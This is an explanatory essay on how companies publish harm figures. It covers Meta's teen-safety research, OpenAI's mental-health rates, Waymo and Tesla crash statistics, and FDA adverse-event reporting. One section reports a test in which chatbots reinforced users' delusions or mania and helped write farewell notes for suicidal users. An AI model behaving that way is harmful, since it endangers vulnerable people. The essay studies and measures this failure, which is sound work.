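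A parent would learn more from the survey, while prevalence is better for checking whether Meta enforces its own rules. Meta could have published both, with the caveats it gave internally.

### Popular posts and CrowdTangle

Facebook has also been selective in what it discloses about the posts people see most. MediaPost's *Facebook Reports Content Improvement, Concedes 'There Is No Perfect Here'* described the company's first Widely Viewed Content Report, which came out in August 2021 and covered the second quarter of that year. Days later the New York Times revealed that Facebook had prepared an edition for the first quarter and shelved it. The most viewed link in that edition was a news article whose headline suggested a coronavirus vaccine might have killed a Florida doctor. Facebook released the shelved edition the next day. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had wanted to make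 fixes first because it knew how much attention the report would attract.

The series was partly a response to figures that Facebook didn't control. Facebook had bought CrowdTangle in 2016, a tool that showed outsiders how many likes, comments and shares each public post received. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, used it to publish daily lists of the ten links with the most interactions, and right-wing American commentators often dominated them. Facebook's executives objected that the lists measured interactions rather than views, and that most of what people saw was much less political.

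They had a point, because a post that 10 million people scroll past may attract fewer comments than one that 200,000 people argue about. But outsiders could use CrowdTangle to investigate their own questions, whereas Facebook chose what went into its own report. The company broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and closed the tool in August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election.

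Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which the company described as more comprehensive because it includes view counts. Academics and non-profit researchers have to apply for access, and most news organisations can't get it. The new tool may support better studies of Facebook, but journalists whose reporting had embarrassed the company lost the tool they had used.

### The Haugen documents and the halted study

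The best-known of Haugen's documents was a slide from Instagram's researchers that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. It added that the slide covered 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and that for each of the other 11, more of the girls who had the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it made things worse.

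Facebook was right about the denominator. Its reply also cited self-reported survey results that were favourable, although Mosseri later gave the weakness of such surveys as a reason for keeping them private. The surveys could not settle whether Instagram caused the girls' unhappiness, because they asked for opinions and had no comparison group.

In 2020, in a project code-named Mercury, Facebook worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happens when people stop using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to court filings by American school districts, described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the company then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about Facebook had tainted the results. One researcher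 insisted internally that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. The filings also allege that Meta later told Congress it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Stone answered that Meta had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. The objection to the method is reasonable. People know when they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. A study of adults who stopped for a week also provides little evidence about teenage girls.

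But a flawed study is a reason to run a better one, or to publish the result with a warning. Outside economists had already published a similar experiment with a similar result. Meta itself cooperated with a much larger experiment, with about 35,000 participants, around the 2020 American election. The results, published in 2025, showed that staying off Facebook for six weeks slightly improved people's emotional state. Meta evidently doesn't suppress every unfavourable finding, though the outside academics in that project controlled what they published.

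Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, quotes an employee who saw a danger in not publishing the Mercury results. The employee asked whether, if the results were bad and leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad".

### The trials of 2026

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. The state had accused the company of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about their effects on children's mental health, AP (2026) reported. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. The state had sought about $2.1 billion, and Meta planned to appeal, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026). A California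 jury also returned a multi-million-dollar verdict against Meta around that time, according to Ward's *Meta's Bay State Blues* (2026).

On 10 April the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's case against Meta go ahead, including the claim that Meta had misled users about its platform's effects. Meta had relied on Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. EPIC welcomed the decision in *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026). If other courts agree, platforms may be liable for their own reassuring statements about harmful posts, even when they can't be sued over the posts themselves.

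Meta then settled the next large cases. In May it settled on undisclosed terms with a Kentucky school district whose lawsuit was a test for about 1,200 others (Fortune, 2026). In August, a week after a federal trial began, it agreed to pay $17 billion, about one month of its 2025 revenue, to settle the claims of 47 states. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, traces the states' investigation back to the newspaper reports of 2021.

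The settlement came before Zuckerberg was due to testify, so that jury never decided whether Meta had deceived anyone. The states had also sued over addictive design and the collection of young children's data, so nobody can tell how much of the $17 billion was for concealment. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), published before the trials, defended the company's record by listing the protections it had introduced since 2017, such as private accounts for teenagers by default. Listing safety features is another choice of metric, because it shows what the company did and not how many teenagers were harmed.

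Under the settlement, an independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff, and will report to a committee of attorneys general. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the public will get summaries. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that Meta also accepted an order not to make false or misleading statements about its safety features. This should discourage the most blatant selective disclosure, but the full audit reports will apparently be confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, complained to Tech Policy Press that parents therefore won't see the data they need to judge the platforms for themselves.

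### Whether the leaks taught companies to study less

Zuckerberg predicted that the leaks would discourage research. On the day Haugen testified to the Senate, he wrote to staff that attacking companies for studying their own effects sends the message that "it's safer not to look at all", and that other companies seemed to have reached that conclusion already. Béjar sent his email about the survey in reply to this note.

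Some of what followed at Meta supports the prediction. Béjar understood that in 2023 the company had cut about half of the Facebook team doing this kind of research. In 2025 current and former employees told Congress that after the Haugen leak, Meta's lawyers had begun screening sensitive research on children in virtual reality. They said the lawyers had advised researchers to describe their findings vaguely, or to involve a lawyer so that the work would stay confidential. Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022.

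The leaks can't fully explain why Meta cut back on research. Meta cut more than 20,000 jobs of all kinds in late 2022 and 2023, so the research team might have shrunk anyway. It also halted Mercury in 2020, a year before Haugen's documents appeared, which suggests it was already wary of bad results. And Zuckerberg's argument suited a company that wanted less scrutiny. Still, executives at other companies could see that Meta had studied its users more thoroughly than most competitors had, and that this research became the best evidence against it.

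The damage came from the gap between what Meta knew and what it published, so a company could also avoid it by publishing more. That would have cost Meta money in the short run, because a company that publishes evidence of harm comes under pressure to act on it. Instagram's research had linked visible like counts to worse mental health in some teenagers. When Instagram tested hiding the counts, Meta maintained that the results were inconclusive. Platformer reported that, according to the attorneys general, Meta had also estimated a 1% loss of advertising revenue and then decided against hiding likes by default.

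Under the settlement, Meta will set up an independent foundation to study teenagers' well-being and share data with it from users who consent, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Researchers there won't have to worry about Meta's advertising revenue, but, as with donated chats, the teenagers in most trouble may be the least willing to share their data.

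## What makes a harm figure credible

Correct calculation is not enough to make a harm figure credible. Ernst & Young confirmed that Meta had followed its own rules in calculating its harm figures, but parents could learn little from those figures about what happened to teenagers on Instagram.

A company should define harm before it starts counting cases. If it sees the results before deciding whether a weary remark is a sign of crisis, it can choose the definition that gives the total it prefers. If the definition has to change later, the company can apply the old and new versions to the same month's data and publish both results. The denominator and comparison group should also suit the question. A parent, for example, might want to know what share of teenage users run into trouble in a week, and whether that share is higher than among similar teenagers who don't use the product.

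For a harm figure to be credible, outsiders need a way to check it, and the company needs something to lose if the figure is wrong. Otherwise readers can't tell true claims from false ones. The company should also publish its detection method's error rate and report on a fixed schedule, so that it can't quietly skip a bad quarter.

Few harm figures pass all these tests, and some failures matter more than others. A figure that is always a third too low can still show whether harm is rising. Giving outsiders access to the underlying records probably matters most, because they can then replace a bad denominator or an odd definition.

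### Figures that hurt their publisher

People tend to believe an unflattering figure because a company has no obvious reason to invent one. American courts admit some second-hand statements for a similar reason, which is that nobody would say something so damaging to himself unless he believed it. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate when it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning.

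A credible figure can still be inaccurate. A company with poor software can honestly publish a number that is far too high or too low. A company can also publish an unflattering figure while withholding a much larger one. Uber's published count of 5,981 sexual assault reports was embarrassing, but the company had received far more reports in the categories it left out.

It isn't always clear that a figure hurts its publisher. A newspaper reader may be alarmed by 1.2 million suicidal users a week, while an investor may be reassured that they are only 0.15% of users. A count of distressed users also hurts a company less than a count of its product's bad answers, because the company can say the users were already unwell.

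Readers have reason to be especially careful when one document contains both unflattering and flattering figures. OpenAI published its distress rates, which were bad publicity, alongside the favourable claim that faulty responses had fallen by 65% to 80%. Its candour about the distress rates is only weak evidence for the claimed improvement.

### False alarms among a million users

Suppose a chatbot has one million users, of whom 500 are in crisis. A classifier, software that flags users who show signs of crisis, finds 80% of the 500. It also wrongly flags a tiny share of the other users.

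| | 0.03% of the others flagged | 0.1% of the others flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People in crisis among the flags | 400 | 400 |
| False alarms | about 300 | about 1,000 |
| Reported rate | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Share of flags that are real | 57% | 29% |

The true rate is 0.05% in both columns. Both versions of the software are right about at least 99.9% of the people who are fine, but there are so many of these people that the remaining errors substantially raise the reported rate. If the company replaced the worse version with the better one, its reported rate would halve without anyone becoming safer.

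A company that knows its error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the first column this gives (0.07% − 0.03%) ÷ (80% − 0.03%), or about 0.05%. Readers can't do this calculation without the false-alarm rate. A reported 0.07% would mean about 875 people in crisis if the software never raised a false alarm, but it could mean none if the software wrongly flagged 0.07% of users.

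Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the software finds. Precision is fairly easy to measure, because reviewers can read a sample of the flagged conversations. Recall is much harder to measure. In this example the software misses 100 people among more than 999,000 unflagged users, so a reviewer picking unflagged users at random would have to check about 10,000 to find one. The company can save effort by concentrating on users who were nearly flagged, but this won't find people the software came nowhere near flagging.

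### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania is 0.07% of weekly users. In a footnote to its October 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged the trade-off between precision and recall, but it published neither and didn't say whether it had corrected the 0.07% for errors.

The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when judging the chatbot's responses, so their disagreement affects the estimated fall in undesired responses, not the share of users in distress. Whether 71% is good depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. Two clinicians who each approved half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, but if each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time. OpenAI published only the raw agreement, without correcting for chance.

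Random disagreement of this kind usually makes a difference between two models look smaller than it is, so it may have led OpenAI to understate its progress. That holds only if the clinicians didn't know which model wrote each response, and OpenAI's post doesn't mention whether they knew.

A week after the post, Georgetown Law (2025) published a wider criticism by three former officials of American consumer protection agencies. They objected that OpenAI hadn't explained why it chose its categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. This is partly unfair, because OpenAI had explained that psychosis and mania are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. However, it gave no reason for omitting substance abuse. The former officials also questioned how independent the clinicians were and whether OpenAI would listen to advice that threatened its revenue.

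Their strongest objection was that OpenAI had offered "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics" and had not committed to regular updates. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, made a similar point in the New York Times. He argued that the company claimed to have reduced serious mental health problems but gave no rates from earlier months for comparison, and he asked it to report on a regular schedule. This criticism has held up best, because OpenAI's posts on mental health in February and May 2026 gave no new rates.

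The Georgetown group also wanted companies to disclose safety data in real time. That would probably be a mistake for rare harms, because reviewers need time to remove false alarms. A quarterly figure with error rates would be more useful than a live one without them.

### Waymo's benchmark

Self-driving car companies publish harm figures that outsiders can check much more thoroughly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

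Waymo takes its benchmark for human drivers from police records in the cities where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that the government estimates go unreported to the police.

Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the adjusted human benchmark of 3.77. Without that last adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%. A sceptical reader can undo the adjustment because Waymo explains it. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

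Waymo also publishes confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have moved a figure. These matter because the 95% reduction is based on about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%.

Luck matters more when the mileage is small. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in both Atlanta and Los Angeles. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about two such crashes over Waymo's 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, and they would have had none about 15% of the time. Over Waymo's 67 million miles in Los Angeles, they would have had about ten, so luck is a very poor explanation for zero crashes there.

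Waymo records changes to its data or methods in public release notes, as it did after federal reporting rules changed (Waymo, 2025). It also lets anyone download the identification numbers of the crashes it counts, which researchers can use to look up the reports it filed with the government.

### Checking Waymo against compulsory crash reports

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, America's road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. For cars that drive themselves, it must also report crashes in which a vehicle needed towing and file monthly reports on many less serious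 crashes.

The duty to report a crash applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A company must report even if it learned of the crash from a newspaper or a lawsuit and hasn't verified the facts. NHTSA estimates that compliance takes the whole industry 19,208 hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs.

Regulators can also penalize or investigate companies for incomplete or late reports. In 2023 a robotaxi made by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In September 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025).

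The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, used the compulsory reports to check Waymo's safety record. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024. After removing many duplicates and events such as a parking gate arm hitting a car, they had 736 crashes. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

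Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (confidence interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, close to the 82% in Waymo's own study, although the two studies covered different periods and used different methods.

The match is good evidence that Waymo isn't inventing its record, but the check has limits. The mileage came from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo's researchers write a checklist for such studies. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover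 different crashes, and IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across a wider area that includes Oakland.

Journalists can use the reports too. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and found that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault was probably one in Austin in which a wheel had come off.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because self-driving car companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. For chatbots, the harm count is missing instead. OpenAI announces how many people use ChatGPT, but few laws require it to report cases of harm. A crash is also harder to hide than a conversation, because it leaves a damaged car and often a police report.

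### Tesla's comparison

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while a human watches the road. In November 2025 Tesla reported that cars using FSD had 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles, or one every 5.1 million miles. Tesla put the American average at one every 698,781 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), and therefore advertised that cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than average.

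| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | Software alone | Software, with a human ready to take over |
| Crashes behind the human benchmark | The same kinds that Waymo counts | Crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, whether or not an airbag deployed |
| Human drivers in the benchmark | Drivers of passenger vehicles on similar streets in the same cities | Drivers of all vehicles nationwide |

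The mismatch in the second row could be large. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators pointed out that Tesla counts its own crashes by airbag deployment and could have used federal airbag figures for the benchmark too. If airbags deployed in half of the crashes that needed a tow truck, the American average would be one airbag crash every 1.4 million miles, and Tesla's advantage would shrink from about sevenfold to less than fourfold.

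The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla. Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla acknowledges a benchmark of cars more than 12 years old. New cars from many manufacturers have safety features that prevent crashes, so some of the difference in crash rates is not due to FSD.

Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, while NHTSA requires a report if it was on within 30. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes over but crashes eight seconds later, Tesla has to report the crash to NHTSA but counts it as manual driving in its own statistics. This makes FSD look better and human drivers look worse.

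Tesla admits that its benchmark has limitations, but considers the safety benefit "clear and undeniable" because Full Self-Driving also does better than manual driving in Teslas. That comparison removes the difference in the cars' ages, but not the effect of drivers choosing when to use the system.

Suppose that software and humans are equally safe, with one crash every 5 million miles on easy roads and one every million miles on hard ones. If 90% of the software's miles are on easy roads, it has 2.8 crashes every 10 million miles. If humans drive half their miles on easy roads and half on hard ones, they have 6. The software appears more than twice as safe, though it is no safer on either kind of road. Tesla's separate figures for highways and other roads reduce this problem, but drivers can still switch the system off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction.

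The benchmark for minor collisions is even weaker. Tesla found no suitable national figure, so it multiplied the national rate of major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own manually driven cars. The comparison therefore repeats much of the information in the major-collision figure, including its errors.

Reuters asked 11 traffic safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten called the result misleading marketing. Reuters described Waymo's method as comparatively rigorous (republished in Carrier Management, 2026).

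Tesla has since published more detailed evidence for European regulators in its *Article 39* dashboard, which defines its comparison groups and explains its statistics. One of its studies reports no collisions "due to" FSD in 793,000 miles of testing in eight European countries. But at Tesla's own figure for the American average, ordinary drivers would also have about a one in three chance of covering that distance without a major collision. The study's count also depends on someone's judgment about which collisions were the software's fault.

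### Redacted crash reports

The compulsory crash reports should also let outsiders check Tesla's claims, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly every crash description they read. For most of a year, Tesla was the only robotaxi operator that redacted the whole description of every crash.

In May 2026 Tesla released the descriptions of all 17 of its robotaxi crashes. According to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, most weren't the fault of the automated system. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that at least two happened while a remote operator was driving, including one in which the operator drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence. Tesla had therefore hidden a record that was in some ways better than people suspected, as companies may do when they conceal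 everything by habit.

Tesla still blacks out most of its reports on driver-assistance crashes. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matches the redacted reports to fatal accidents in the news, one at a time. This method can identify individual crashes but can't produce a crash rate.

The senators asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, road type, and the data behind any public safety claim. Teoh and colleagues made similar proposals, including a ban on redacting an entire description. NHTSA had already declined in May to expand the reports, which it regards as an early warning of defects rather than a way to rank companies. However, it plans to make the reporting order a permanent rule.

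### Transluce's simulated users

Outsiders cannot check a chatbot's harm rate against compulsory reports, so independent testers simulate users instead. On 31 August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the largest independent test so far of how chatbots respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It created 157 simulated users and ran more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from eight developers. Software graded the responses for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

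According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic searched real conversations and gave Transluce anonymous patterns, not the conversations themselves, to make the simulated users more realistic. Transluce published a dataset based on these patterns, but it still had to trust that each company had described its users accurately.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed suicide, but many still helped with a farewell note or a story that seemed to be about the user's own death. Axios reports that responses increasingly combine a suggestion to seek help with the harmful material. A developer that counted every answer with a hotline number as safe would record these responses as successes.

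Transluce can verify comparisons between models because it tests every model with the same simulated users. Its results support at least the direction of OpenAI's claim that newer models handle these conversations better than GPT-4o did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave it special access, which it used to compare their consumer apps with the versions for programmers that most outside testers study. Apart from banners offering help, the apps weren't generally safer. Transluce could test the older models only in the versions for programmers, so people who used those models in the apps may have had a different experience.

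The test can't measure how often these failures happen to real people. Many of its 157 simulated users are deliberately difficult cases, and the share of real conversations that are similarly difficult is unknown. Suppose a model fails in 20% of difficult conversations and 1% of ordinary ones. If 1% of real conversations are difficult, it fails in about 1.2% of all conversations, but if 30% are difficult, it fails in 6.7%. Calculating the overall rate takes both the failure rates from the test and the share of real conversations that are difficult, which only the developer can provide.

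Transluce published more than 50,000 transcripts and over a million grades, so other researchers can grade the transcripts again and see whether they agree. It also published a template of the contract that the three companies signed, which readers can check for terms that would let a company influence the results. It followed AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, in disclosing its working conditions and how they might affect its independence and access. This openness is unusual, but it doesn't prove that the results are right.

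### Access to real conversations

An auditor inside the company could measure what Transluce can't. Unlike Ernst & Young at Meta, the auditor would have to check the labels as well as the arithmetic, by having clinicians grade a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations. That would give the error rates OpenAI left out. Strangers would be reading very private messages, so the company would need to remove names and probably keep the sample on its own computers.

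Public conversations are a cheaper substitute for a developer's own usage data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes a test of this substitute at OpenAI. The researchers took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which users agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024, and had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. Software graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure, including poor handling of mental health and self-harm. The researchers then compared the results with estimates from each model's real use.

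Predictions from the public conversations were within a factor of about three of the real failure rates on average, but the range covering 95% of them extended to a factor of 11 in each direction. If an outsider estimated a failure rate of 0.1%, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.1%. Such estimates are precise enough to distinguish a rare failure from a common one, but not to tell whether a company's rate fell by half. Predictions were far worse for failures that arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks.

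Only OpenAI could run this check, because only OpenAI had the real rates. The study also shows that OpenAI estimates how often individual models fail in real conversations, so it would find it hard to argue that publishing such figures regularly is technically impossible.

Donated conversations give much more detail about far fewer people. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 stories of delusions linked to chatbots. Researchers who drew partly on this collection analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, about 21,000 each. They concluded that the user and the chatbot both contribute to a delusion, and that the chatbot helps to keep it going. The project's founder estimates that only about 5% of the cases began with someone seeking therapy, which suggests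 that developers should also look for harm in conversations that don't start as emotional support.

Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from donated conversations, because people send them in when something has gone wrong. Donations are still useful for finding harms that a company hasn't thought to count, and collecting them doesn't require the company's permission.

The Center for Humane Technology favours a system in which AI companies keep their data and researchers send them questions. It would resemble Sentinel, which the American drug regulator uses to query health records that stay with hospitals and insurers. A researcher might ask each company how many adult users showed signs of planning suicide in March, and in how many cases the chatbot gave a dangerous answer. Each company would run the same software on its own conversations and return only the totals.

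This would make a figure from Google easier to interpret than it is alone, because every company would use the same definition and the same classifier. It would also be fairer than the current system, in which researchers need contacts inside a company and may hesitate to publish results that could end their access. The companies would have to withhold very small totals, since a total for one age group in one town could identify a person. Someone would also have to check that no company had left awkward conversations out of the data.

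The main obstacle is getting the companies to agree, because a company has little reason to join if its competitors stay out. The system would also miss whatever happens after a user closes the app. To find out whether people who received a dangerous answer went on to hurt themselves, researchers would have to link conversations to medical records, with the users' consent.

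## Compulsory reporting of harm from medicines

When a drug company in the United States hears that a patient fell ill while taking its product, it generally has to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA then publishes data from these reports, so the company can't keep an awkward case private. Drug safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, is much older and larger than any system for reporting harm from AI, but it missed one of the worst drug disasters in recent history, the heart attacks caused by the painkiller Vioxx.

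### From a reaction to a changed label

Suppose a woman's liver fails two weeks after she starts a new antibiotic. She or her doctor may report this to the FDA or the manufacturer, but neither has to. If the manufacturer receives a report, it must pass it on to the FDA, according to *Assist With Monitoring Safety*, a guide from the American government research centre NCATS.

The deadline for reporting a reaction depends on whether it is serious and whether it is unexpected. Under the rule in the eCFR, a reaction is serious if it is fatal or life-threatening, if it leads to a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if it may need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. It is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. For example, death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis.

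The company has 15 calendar days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected, and it must investigate the case. Most other reactions go into periodic reports, which are due quarterly for three years after the drug's approval and yearly after that. In each report, the company must analyse the period's cases and list what it has done about them, such as changing the label or starting a study.

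Some people wanted the FDA to require reports of deaths within 24 hours. The agency set out the modern system in its 1985 *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, where it answered that shorter deadlines would mostly produce incomplete reports and "clog up the system with useless information".

A company that doesn't report can lose its approval to sell the drug. The FDA also generally treats whatever employees know as known to the company, so managers can't escape the duty by leaving complaints unread. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) found in *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* that manufacturers sent less than 10% of reports after the 15-day deadline, but were more likely to be late when the patient had died. Deaths may take longer to investigate, but companies also have the most reason to delay reporting them.

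FDA staff search the reports for signals, which are patterns suggesting that a drug may be causing a reaction. The agency publishes a list of new signals every quarter. According to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, the agency may then decide that the drug isn't responsible, ask for more data, require a new warning on the label, or stop sales. A handful of reports can be enough to prompt a new warning. Within four months of approving the antibiotic Zyvox in 2000, the FDA received four reports of a serious bone marrow condition, and the label changed to warn doctors about it.

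In March 2026 the FDA launched a single public database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace seven older ones that together handled about 6 million reports a year. The agency now publishes reports as they come in instead of quarterly, although CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* points out that it is unclear how anyone will check the reports' credibility at that speed. Companies' duties stayed the same, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

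### Reporting without admitting fault

A company can report a reaction without accepting that its drug caused it. Under the American rule, the company "need not admit, and may deny" that its report is an admission. The FDA added this provision in 1985 to match one for medical devices, which it had written after companies raised concerns about product liability. Law Journal Newsletters (2013) explains that without the provision, companies would be reluctant to report for fear of prosecution or lawsuits.

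The provision protects companies less than its wording suggests. The FDA warned from the start that a court might still treat a report as an admission, depending on what the company wrote. Plaintiffs can also use reports to prove that a company had notice of a possible harm. A manufacturer that has received 30 reports of liver failure can't easily deny knowing that its drug might be the cause, even if it denies that the drug caused any of the cases.

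The no-admission rule probably works mainly because reporting is compulsory. A company that hides a report risks losing approval for the drug, and a plaintiff's lawyer can show the jury that it broke the law. Because every manufacturer must report events whether or not it thinks the drug caused them, filing a report doesn't make one company look worse than its competitors. Uber didn't have this protection when it published its assault figures without its competitors doing the same.

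Companies have more discretion over reporting harm found in their own studies of drugs already on sale. If a patient in such a study has a serious and unexpected reaction, the company has to send a 15-day report only if it concludes that there is "a reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. This rule has a practical reason, since studies can produce many events unrelated to the drug, but it lets the company judge the cause in the setting where its evidence is best.

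### Finding a signal without a denominator

*Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) counted 32.8 million reports on drugs in the FDA's database on the day the new system opened in March 2026. Humira, an arthritis drug, had the most, with 662,612. Many people have taken Humira for many years, and the database doesn't record how many, so the count doesn't show that it is more dangerous than other drugs.

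When analysts don't know how many people use a drug, they compare its reports with those for other drugs. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) used British data to develop a simple way to do this. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of one drug's reports that concern a particular reaction, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

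| Invented example | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New antibiotic | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 19,900 | 20,000 |

PRR = [a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)] = (20/400) ÷ (100/20,000) = 5% ÷ 0.5% = 10.

If liver failure made up the same share of reports for the antibiotic as for other medicines, only 2 of the 400 would concern it. Evans and colleagues counted a medicine and a reaction as a signal if the pair had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers are from what chance would produce, and here it is about 136.

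The ratio would be 10 whether the 20 cases came from 10,000 patients (1 in 500) or from 10 million (1 in 500,000), so it doesn't mean that the antibiotic makes liver failure ten times as likely.

The ratio can also change when the risk of liver failure hasn't. If the antibiotic caused fewer rashes and headaches, so that b fell from 380 to 80, the ratio would rise to 40 with the same 20 liver failures. If b stayed at 380 but a newspaper scare about a different drug prompted 900 extra reports of liver failure, the share for other drugs would rise to 4.8%, the antibiotic's ratio would drop to about 1, and its signal would disappear.

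Most signals do not point to a new harm. When Evans and colleagues applied their method to 15 recently launched drugs, they got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illness, and 17%, about 82, needed further investigation.

For that closer look, clinicians read the individual reports. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) says that many published papers skip this step and present the ratios as proof of cause or as a ranking of drugs by safety. A public database of chatbot incidents would probably be misused in the same way.

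### Missing reports, surges and duplicates

Most reactions never reach the database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries that compared official reports with the cases researchers found by searching intensively. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was lower but still 85%. In Canada, only 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction reached the national programme over six years, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

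Scaling up the number of reports to account for missing cases gives an uncertain total, because estimates of the share missing vary. If 94% of cases are missing, 60 reports would mean 1,000 real cases. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, and at those rates the same 60 reports would mean about 330 or 3,000 cases.

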